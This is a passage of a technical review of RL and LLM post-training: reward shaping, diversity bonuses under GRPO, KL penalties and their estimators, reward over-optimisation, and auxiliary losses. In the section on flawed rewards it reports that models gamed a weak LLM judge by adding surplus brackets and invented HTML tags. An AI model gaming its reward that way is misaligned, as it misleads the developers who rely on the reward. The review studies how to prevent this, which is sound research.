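| GRM, D = 1 | 10 per version | lower (p = 0.009 normalised, p = 0.031 not normalised) |
| PIES | 20 | lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, but not reported as significant |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because of the discount correction. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 a bonus given at the start requires a deduction about 10¹⁹ times as large at the end. After such penalties the agents stood still. GRM worked best with the shortest delay, which keeps the correction small, but still did worse than plain RND.

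PIES did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus weight approached zero and never recovered. Fading out a bonus therefore restores the base optimum as the target, but the agent can lose behaviour it learned with the bonus. ADOPES kept the bonus until the end of training and scored highest. The evidence for its advantage over plain RND is modest, since it comes from one game and the p-value is not far below 0.05.

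### Potentials that depend on everything learned so far

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats all of training as a single decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state includes everything the agent has observed since training began, so a learning algorithm is a policy in this process. The value of a state splits into the value of the agent's position and the value of the information it has gathered. A noisy screen produces large prediction errors, but its information has no value because it never helps the agent earn more reward.

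They prove an exact result and an approximate one, for different objectives. The exact result is that a potential that depends on the whole history doesn't change which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. It applies when a developer trains the learning algorithm itself and judges it by everything it earns while learning. In their test, an agent had ten pulls on two levers that paid out 10% and 90% of the time. A bonus for repeating whichever lever paid out first taught the agent a permanent habit of repeating it too often. Using the count of these repeats as a potential instead sped up training, and the agent still learned the best strategy.

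Most developers care about the final policy instead, and for them the guarantee is approximate and holds only after enough training. It requires a potential that never decreases and has an upper limit. A policy can benefit more from the shaping than other policies only by raising the potential more than they do, and the room for further increases shrinks towards zero. For any margin, however small, after some point in training the policy that scores best with shaping falls short of the base optimum by less than that margin. The proof covers policies that the learning algorithm reaches. It also assumes episodes of equal length, so if an episode ends early, the developer has to add the remaining shaping rewards at its last step.

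When only one of 100 levers gives a reward, a suitable potential is the number of different levers tried so far. Once the agent has tried them all, the potential stays at 100. With γ = 0.9, every pull then adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, whichever lever the agent chooses. In experiments with 32 runs, this potential made agents try more levers early on, and they still settled on the rewarded one. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls made them alternate between that lever and the others indefinitely.

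Lidayan and colleagues also tested Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per time step. With a bonus for distance from the valley floor, the agent avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, smoothed over time, sped up learning and still led the car to the goal.

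Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling novelty bonuses at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned remains useful in the next one. Their own potential retains the credit for that learning, but at any given moment it only approximately preserves the optimum. They also suggest fixing curiosity bonuses by rewarding increases in the prediction model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching random images cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely.

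### Diversity bonuses for language models

A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so a count bonus on whole responses would hardly fade. Prediction-error bonuses have the noisy-screen problem in text too, because random digits never become predictable. Many recent methods therefore compare responses sampled for the same prompt and reward those that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods from 2025 and 2026. One multiplies each response's quality by its average distance in meaning from the others. Another subtracts a penalty for each group member with the same final answer. A third rewards unusual wording and formulas only when the answer is correct.

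These bonuses don't fade by themselves. They depend on the current group, so a rare answer gets as large a bonus at step 10,000 as at step 10. The bonus continues to bias the optimum unless the developer reduces its weight to zero. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained with constant weights in their experiments.

Whether that bias is harmful depends on how people will use the model. Several of the surveyed methods are evaluated with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a set of problems. Method A solves 60% of them and method B solves the other 40%, but the model can't tell which one a problem needs. If it always uses A, it solves 60% of the problems whether it takes one sample or eight. If it chooses at random each time, it solves 50% with one sample and 99.6% with eight. Choosing at random therefore loses 10 percentage points for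 a developer who takes one answer per problem, but gains almost 40 for one who can check eight. For the second developer, diversity belongs in the base objective. A model that could always tell which method to use would score 100% on both measures.

### GRPO with a group-dependent bonus

Adding a diversity bonus to GRPO trains the model on a different objective from the one the developer wrote down. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, which is harmless when each reward depends on only one response. With a diversity bonus, an unusual response also raises the other responses' rewards, because they now differ from it. This raises the mean, which lowers the unusual response's advantage.

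In a group of two, the effect cancels the bonus completely. If both answers have quality 0.8 and the bonus triples the reward when they differ, two different answers earn 2.4 each and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. Both advantages are zero in either case because the two rewards are equal, so the bonus doesn't change the update.

Gao and colleagues prove a general formula for groups of K responses. The correct update credits a response with its own reward plus its full effect on the rewards of the others. GRPO instead gives that effect a weight of −1/(K − 1). For a bonus based on symmetric comparisons between pairs, GRPO therefore applies only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of the intended strength. This fraction is zero for K = 2, a third for K = 4 and three sevenths for K = 8, and it stays below half for any group size.

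They tested the formula on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, with prompts that offered four options with quality scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the share of its group that chose a different option. If the model chooses option i with probability πᵢ, the average reward is the expected quality plus 1 − Σπᵢ². The average reward is highest when the probabilities are 53.75%, 28.75%, 13.75% and 3.75%. The corrected update in the table, which they call Team-GRPO, credits each response with K times the change it makes to the group's mean reward.

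| Update rule | Group size | Predicted answer mix (%) | Mix after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| The same | 4 | 87.5 / 12.5 / 0 / 0 | 87.8 / 12.2 / 0 / 0 |
| The same | 8 | 79.2 / 20.8 / 0 / 0 | 79.7 / 20.3 / 0 / 0 |
| GRPO with the division | 4 | 68.7 / 31.3 / 0 / 0 | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0 / 0 |
| GRPO with the division | 8 | 71.3 / 28.7 / 0 / 0 | 71.7 / 28.3 / 0 / 0 |
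| Team-GRPO | 4 | 53.7 / 28.7 / 13.8 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 28.8 / 13.6 / 4.5 |

GRPO's error helps a developer whose base objective is quality alone. Undivided GRPO with groups of four produces an average quality of 0.94, while the mix that the bonus specifies averages 0.71 and includes some worthless answers. For a developer who wants the variety, the same error defeats the purpose of the bonus. Tripling the weight of this type of bonus corrects the error in undivided GRPO with groups of four, but no weight corrects it with groups of two. When the bonus multiplies quality by distance, no weight generally works.

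That multiplied form can even reduce variety. In a group of two, GRPO's advantage is half the difference in quality, multiplied by (1 + weight × distance), so a larger weight pushes the model harder towards the better answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained models with such a reward and tested them on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, with ten samples per prompt and results averaged over three runs.

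| Model | Quality of first sample | Distinct answers among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.58 | 4.33 |
| GRPO, group of 2 | 9.04 | 2.65 |
| Team-GRPO, group of 2 | 8.51 | 4.56 |
| GRPO, group of 8 | 9.07 | 3.51 |
| Team-GRPO, group of 8 | 8.70 | 4.55 |

With groups of two, the correction lowers single-sample quality by about half a point and restores the variety. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. NoveltyBench scores quality with a reward model, so these results don't measure pass@k on problems with checked answers.

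Rewarding pass@k directly can fail in the same way. If every response in a group earns 1 whenever any of them is correct, all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing. Larger groups don't always help. In exact calculations with a reward equal to correctness times the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO settles at 67% of the achievable value with groups of two and only 44% with groups of eight, because it converges on a single correct strategy.

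## KL penalties and entropy bonuses

KL penalties can also help to keep training from narrowing a model's answers. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

summed over all responses y to a prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With only two possible answers, a model that is right half the time has a divergence of 0.22 from a reference that is right 20% of the time.

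### The best policy under a KL penalty

The training objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the strength of the penalty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

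Suppose the reference gives the right answer with probability 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 1, the right answer has a weight of 0.2 × e = 0.54 and the wrong answers keep a total weight of 0.8, so the best policy is right with probability 0.54/1.34 = 0.40. That probability rises to 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.9998 at β = 0.1.

The bias is therefore small for answers the reference produces fairly often and large for rare ones. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. If the reference produces the answer once in 22,000 attempts, the penalised optimum gives it a probability of 50%, but if the reference produces it once in a million, that probability is only 2%. Such cases are common in text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that whole sequences can have astronomically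 small probabilities when no single token has probability zero. The penalised optimum still never scores below the reference, because the reference has a penalty of zero.

The penalty also breaks ties between equally rewarded answers. If the reference gives two right answers probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the best policy keeps their ratio at three to one for any positive β. Without a penalty, every split between them is equally good.

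The right strength, β, depends on what the developer measures. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that rewarding pass@k with strength β has the same optimum as rewarding single answers with strength β/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)) on each prompt, where p* is the best policy's pass rate on that prompt. The table gives the resulting strengths for β = 0.5.

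| Reference pass rate | Best pass rate, rewarding single answers | Best pass rate, rewarding pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewarding pass@4 is equivalent to lowering β to 0.29 on the hard prompt and raising it to 0.81 on the easier one. Matrenok and colleagues used this equivalence to train for pass@k with a single response per prompt, and matched the results of a method that needs several.

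### Entropy bonuses

Entropy, −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x), is largest when every response is equally likely. If there are N possible responses, the policy's KL divergence from a uniform reference equals log N minus its entropy. Since log N is constant, adding β times the entropy to the reward gives the same optimal policy as subtracting β times this KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the theory of KL penalties as a straightforward extension of the theory of entropy bonuses.

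A uniform reference suits a robot with four possible moves better than a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. If exactly one of them is right, the best policy gives it at least half the probability only when β is below about 0.009. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.00009. Above that limit, nearly all the probability goes to gibberish. Real questions have many acceptable responses, but these are still a tiny share of all possible strings. A trained reference model, by contrast, already gives gibberish almost no weight.

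An entropy bonus preserves the optimum in the limit if its weight falls to zero, and biases it otherwise. Matrenok and colleagues note that, in practice, entropy bonuses have brought limited or sensitive improvements compared with methods designed for repeated attempts.

### Fixed and moving references

Developers can also reset the reference to the current policy before each update, so that the penalty limits the change in each update instead of the total change. Each update then reweights the current policy, and the effects multiply. The table continues the example with β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.2 for the right answer. It assumes that each update reaches the best policy for its own penalised objective.

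| Updates | Fixed reference | Reference reset to the current policy at every update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.9995 |

After n updates, a KL penalty with a moving reference reaches the policy that a fixed reference would give at β/n. This penalty is a trust region, and it preserves the optimum in the limit if the right answer starts with nonzero probability. With a fixed reference, the same β leaves the model at 40% however long it trains.

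In large training runs, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the data come from a slightly older version. Zhang therefore uses a moving reference, measuring the divergence from whichever version produced the data. This also removes the need to store a separate reference model.

Resetting the reference only occasionally is a compromise. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, leaving the model almost no room to change. It therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model from time to time and restarted the optimiser's running averages.

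Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed β matched the resets, and neither did lowering β on a schedule that gave the same optimum at each stage, although the schedule beat a constant β. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the long runs between resets, which settle in flat regions where small changes to the parameters barely alter the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. On the strongest model tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

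Many recent projects drop the KL penalty when an automatic checker supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, says that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none, while other domains benefit from different strengths. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models without supervised fine-tuning, and that a model that already reasons well gains stability and variety from keeping it.

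### Penalising only the mix of right answers

A KL penalty also protects skills from earlier training, but it does so by resisting every change, including improvements. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects. Its starting point is forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two policies and averages over the reference's responses. (The usual penalty is reverse KL.) If q is the reference's pass rate, forward KL splits into three parts:

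KL(π_ref ‖ π) = D(pass rates) + q · D(right answers) + (1 − q) · D(wrong answers).

Each D is a KL divergence. The first compares the two policies' pass rates, and the others compare how the policies divide their probability among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 20% to 80% without changing the split within either group. The last two divergences are zero, but the first is 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) = 0.83, so the penalty comes entirely from the improvement in pass rate.

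The paper proves that if the reference is right sometimes but not always, both forward and reverse KL leave the best pass rate strictly between q and 1, for any β above zero. For reverse KL the best pass rate is the one worked out earlier. For forward KL it is

[1 − β + √((β − 1)² + 4βq)] / 2.

The proposed repair, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), keeps only the comparison between right answers.

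| β, with q = 0.2 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 1 |

Forward KL has a much larger gap at low β because the penalty grows without limit as the model stops giving any response that the reference gives, even a wrong one. Under CoKL, every optimal policy is always right and divides its probability among right answers exactly as the reference does. CoKL therefore keeps only some of the policies that are optimal under the reward alone. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts.

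In training, CoKL raises the probability of right answers sampled from the reference and lowers that of right answers sampled from the current model, so the two effects on the pass rate cancel. When the current model produces no right answers in a group, only the first effect remains. It can only encourage a higher pass rate, so it doesn't reintroduce the gap. That result holds for freshly sampled responses, but not for the reweighted older ones that the practical version uses.

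The main experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. Three Qwen3 models learned mathematics and then trained on general chat. During chat training, the penalty applied to mathematics prompts and the chat reward to chat prompts. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept everything it learned, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained with no penalty. A chat score of 100 means it improved as much as that unpenalised model.

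| Penalty | 0.6B: mathematics / chat | 1.7B: mathematics / chat | 4B: mathematics / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL on right answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

The −340 means that the largest model forgot more than four times as much mathematics with the usual penalty as with none, although this scale exaggerates differences when the unpenalised model forgets little. On the two larger models, most of the improvement over reverse KL comes from switching to forward KL, and CoKL adds a little more. CoKL beats the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.4 points, averaged over mathematics and chat. Half of CoKL works much like an imitation loss on the reference's right answers. When the researchers removed that half, the 1.7B model's mathematics score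 fell from 75 to 4.

### When the gradient belongs to a different penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens that the model samples. For a sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. Three estimators are common:

- K1 = −log r
- K2 = (log r)²/2
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

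K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. K3 usually varies less and is never negative, and GRPO places it in the loss.

An estimator of the KL divergence can be right on average and still have the wrong gradient. Changing the model alters the divergence by changing both the estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the model samples. The optimiser follows only the first effect when the estimator is in the loss, and only the second when it is subtracted from the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out what each placement does and then trained models with K1 and K3 in both places.

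The table illustrates the size of the error with a one-token answer that the reference model gets right 20% of the time. It shows how strongly each version of the penalty resists an increase in the trained model's probability of answering correctly.

| Estimator and placement | Push at 50% right | Push at 99% right | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 1.39 | 5.98 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | 5.98 | stable |
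| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.19 | −73.8 | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.20 | 79.8 | stable |

Adding K1 to the loss applies no penalty on average, whatever its coefficient, but it still adds noise to the gradient. When K3 is in the reward, the penalty's effect can change sign. For example, when the model gives the correct token 99% probability, the reference gives the rare wrong token 80 times the probability that the model does (r = 80), so K3 is about 75. Subtracting this large penalty from the reward makes the wrong token even less likely, which moves the model further from the reference.

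K3 in the loss, the GRPO version, has the gradient of forward KL for each token. Its optimum is therefore the forward KL one. In the one-token example at β = 0.1, a developer who believes the penalty allows 99.98% accuracy is training towards 92%. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation then changes the balance again, because it rescales the reward but not the penalty.)

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Both stable versions of the penalty worked, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science tests that it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. A larger β lowered performance with either version. When the training data came from much older copies of the model, none of the four versions had the correct gradient,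 but the same two stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty.

Putting K2 in the loss is one of at least two ways to get the right gradient without moving the penalty into the reward. K2 doesn't average to the true divergence, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that its gradient is correct when the samples come from the current model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found K2 smooth and stable in diffusion language models, while K1 in the loss let the model drift without limit.

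The other is the correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For fresh samples that ratio equals 1, so it doesn't change the loss's value, but its gradient supplies the missing effect. In the example at 99%, this adds −73.8 to 79.8, which gives the true value of 5.98. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected version gave extremely large weights to tokens that were much less likely under the model than under the reference, and that the resulting noise made training unstable.

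### Protection against a flawed reward

If the reward is exactly what the developer wants, a fixed KL penalty can only lower the best attainable score. The argument for using it against over-optimisation is that a reward model learns from responses like those the reference model produces, so a flawed reward is most accurate on them.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response, with probabilities and rewards invented for illustration. Good responses have a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and a reward of 1. Bad ones have a probability of 0.7999 and a reward of 0. The third kind is worthless, but the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 2, and its reference probability is 0.0001. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward always produces the third kind.

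| β | Average reward under the best policy | Share of good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 8% |

As β falls, the reward keeps rising while real quality rises and then collapses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), where training on a flawed reward beyond some distance from the starting model made true performance worse. They were less positive about the KL penalty as a remedy, and Ackermann and colleagues cite them as saying that it slows training and may not improve results.

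The example also shows that a moving reference can be dangerous. With β = 1 and the reference reset at every update, the model reaches 91% good responses at the fifth update but falls to 8% at the tenth. A trust region that preserves the optimum of a flawed reward protects only temporarily, so the developer has to stop training before the responses get worse.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was based on a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the known answer. The other came from a small language model acting as a judge, which was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives true accuracy after training.

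| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the reliable rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, it kept the larger model from failing almost completely. Without a penalty, models learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers reused a conservative β from earlier experiments, so a tuned penalty might have done better in all four cases.

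Gradient regularisation, the paper's own method, subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flat regions. At an exact optimum of the flawed reward, that gradient is zero, so the extra term is also zero and the best policies stay the same. Its benefit must therefore come from which policies training reaches. The theory behind it assumes continuous actions and doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

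### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail at any strength if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's rewards have heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Rewards have heavy tails when the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

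For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A policy could copy the reference 99% of the time and otherwise give responses with rewards above 1,000. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward for a divergence of only about 0.08. Giving responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times adds at least as much for a divergence of about 0.0002. Almost every response is unchanged, so real quality hardly changes, even though the training objective is very high. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10, and extreme responses would no longer add so much reward for so little divergence.

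Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a light tail but no upper limit, then the quality of the best policy grows without limit as β falls. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Independence fails in the three-response example, where the overrated responses are all worthless, and quality collapses even though no reward exceeds 2.

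To check for reward errors extreme enough to defeat a KL penalty, "Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models. It scored 30,000 random token sequences with each and, for one of them, 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were very rare, and one was ambiguous. The paper also searched for sequences that would fool the larger model. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These models therefore don't seem to have errors that would defeat the penalty, though a future reward might. A reward with an upper limit, such as a checker's score of 0 or 1, rules out this particular failure.

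## Auxiliary losses

Unlike the usual KL penalty, an auxiliary loss adds a second task. The developer trains on

L_main + λL_aux,

where the two losses share parameters, λ sets the strength of the second, and only the main loss measures what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning the second task is often prediction. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, mention agents that also learn to predict rewards or the end of an episode. An agent that can predict these things has useful internal features, and may then need less experience to learn the main task. Other auxiliary losses regulate the network itself, for example by spreading work evenly over its parts.

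### When the second loss moves the minimum

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the main loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Adding the auxiliary loss with weight λ gives a total loss with slope 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ, so the minimum is at θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Best θ | Main loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.008 |
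| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.83 |

The auxiliary loss shifts the optimum away from θ = 1, but a small weight λ raises the main loss only slightly. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the optimum about nine times as far from 1 and increases the main loss there about 80-fold, because that loss grows roughly with the square of λ. If λ falls to zero during training, the optimum returns to θ = 1. If the auxiliary loss were (θ − 1)⁴, both losses would be lowest at θ = 1, so no positive λ would move the optimum.

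Extra parameters can create a shared optimum. If we change the auxiliary loss to (θ + φ)², and the main loss ignores φ, both losses are zero at θ = 1 and φ = −1 for any λ. Large networks have far more of this freedom, so a shared minimum is more plausible for them, but they lose that freedom as their capacity is used up.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed this with small models that learned mostly English and then trained on Spanish. An auxiliary loss penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other, and λ determined how much. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language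 model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the 6-million-parameter model can store at most 3 megabytes. Developers who want models that are cheap to run train them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so full models also occur outside laboratory tests.

### Dropping the auxiliary gradient when it conflicts

A fixed λ applies the auxiliary loss even after it has stopped helping. Du and colleagues proposed checking at every step. Let g be the gradient of the main loss on the shared parameters and a the gradient of the auxiliary loss. Their rule computes the cosine between them,

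cos(g, a) = g·a / (‖g‖‖a‖),

and updates the shared parameters with g + a if the cosine is at least zero, or with g alone if it is negative. A second version multiplies a by the cosine whenever that is positive.

With a single parameter, the cosine can only be 1 or −1 unless a gradient is zero. In the example, both losses push θ up when it is below 0, so the rule uses both. Between 0 and 1, the main loss pushes θ up and the auxiliary loss pushes it down, so the rule drops the auxiliary gradient. Above 1, both push it down, so the rule uses both again. With small enough steps, training therefore ends at θ = 1 from any starting point, whereas the plain sum with λ = 0.1 ends at 0.909.

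The proof uses the fact that g·(g + a) is at least ‖g‖² when g·a is not negative. A small enough step along the combined gradient therefore lowers the main loss whenever g isn't zero. Du and colleagues conclude that training converges to a critical point of the main loss, where its gradient is zero. The result holds even if a is not the gradient of any loss, which matters for reinforcement-learning updates such as Q-learning.

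They do not prove that the rule makes training reach a critical point faster, and they give an example in which it slows training down. When there are several critical points, the theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

Real training also estimates g from small batches, which can bring back part of the bias. Suppose half the batches have the main loss (θ − 0.5)² and half have (θ − 1.5)², so the average is still lowest at 1. Near θ = 1, the first kind of batch pushes θ down, as the auxiliary loss does, and the second pushes it up. A rule that checks one batch at a time therefore uses the auxiliary gradient half the time. With λ = 0.1, training settles around 1/(1 + 0.05) = 0.952, about halfway between the plain sum's answer and the correct value of 1.

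The optimiser can undo the guarantee too, a problem that *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) investigates in networks trained on physical equations. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the main loss has gradient g = (10, 1) and the auxiliary loss has gradient a = (1, −9). Their dot product is 10 − 9 = 1, so a passes the rule's test and is added to g, giving (11, −8). If the optimiser divides the first entry by 20 and leaves the second alone, the step follows (0.55, −8). The dot product of this with g is 5.5 − 8 = −2.5, so the step raises the main loss. Du and colleagues foresaw trouble with such optimisers but had not observed any.

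The experiments support a modest claim. In one, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits rotated. At 45 degrees, the error was 2.15% with the main task alone, 2.36% with both losses and 2.10% with the rule. At 135 degrees, the errors were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%, so the rule removed only a third of the error that the auxiliary loss had added. When the auxiliary loss was imitation of a perfect teacher, the rule did worse than adding the losses, because noise made helpful gradients appear to conflict with those of the main task.

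### Later tests against plain weighting

Later methods edit conflicting gradients instead of dropping them. PCGrad, for instance, removes from each task's gradient the part that points against another task's gradient. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several related methods with simply adding the losses. None consistently beat the plain sum in image classification or reinforcement learning once every method had ordinary safeguards against overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from these methods came mainly from reduced overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also provide.

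Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* that the ranking of such methods changed from one vision dataset to another. Poor results on some tasks correlated with differences in the size of the tasks' gradients, not with the angle between them. Scaling each loss according to its gradient's size worked about as well as using fixed weights found through a compute-intensive search. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that methods for resolving conflicts can harm performance.

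These comparisons are only indirect evidence about Du and colleagues' rule. They don't test it, and they score a model on all its tasks, whereas the rule protects one task and treats the other as expendable. Still, they give a developer little reason to start with anything more complicated than a well-chosen λ.

### Balancing the experts

The most widely used auxiliary loss in large language models regulates a mixture of experts. Such a model replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Without the auxiliary loss, the router tends to choose the same few experts. Those experts get most of the training and the computers that hold them become a bottleneck, while the other experts continue to perform poorly.

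The usual remedy adds a balancing loss,

N(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one. If all shares and probabilities are 0.25, the loss is 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. The shares are counts, which have no gradient, so the loss works by lowering the router's probabilities for busy experts.

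This pressure doesn't depend on which expert predicts the text best. If 70% of tokens are prose and 30% are code, and each of two experts is better at one of them, equal loads require the router to send two sevenths of the prose to the code expert. If that expert has enough capacity to learn prose too, both losses can be low. Otherwise the language loss rises.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that equal loads don't minimize the balancing loss. With two experts, for example, the router might send 75% of tokens to the first with a probability just above 0.5, and the rest to the second with near certainty. The first expert's average probability is then about 0.375, and the loss is 2 × (0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.625) = 0.875, less than the 1 that equal loads give.

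Batch size also changes the target. If a batch contains only code, a loss computed on that batch still pushes the router to spread the code over all experts. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a running average of the router's probabilities, which lets individual batches stay uneven. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), computing the balance over a wider set of tokens improved validation loss for a model with 9.6 billion parameters.

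### Balancing without a loss

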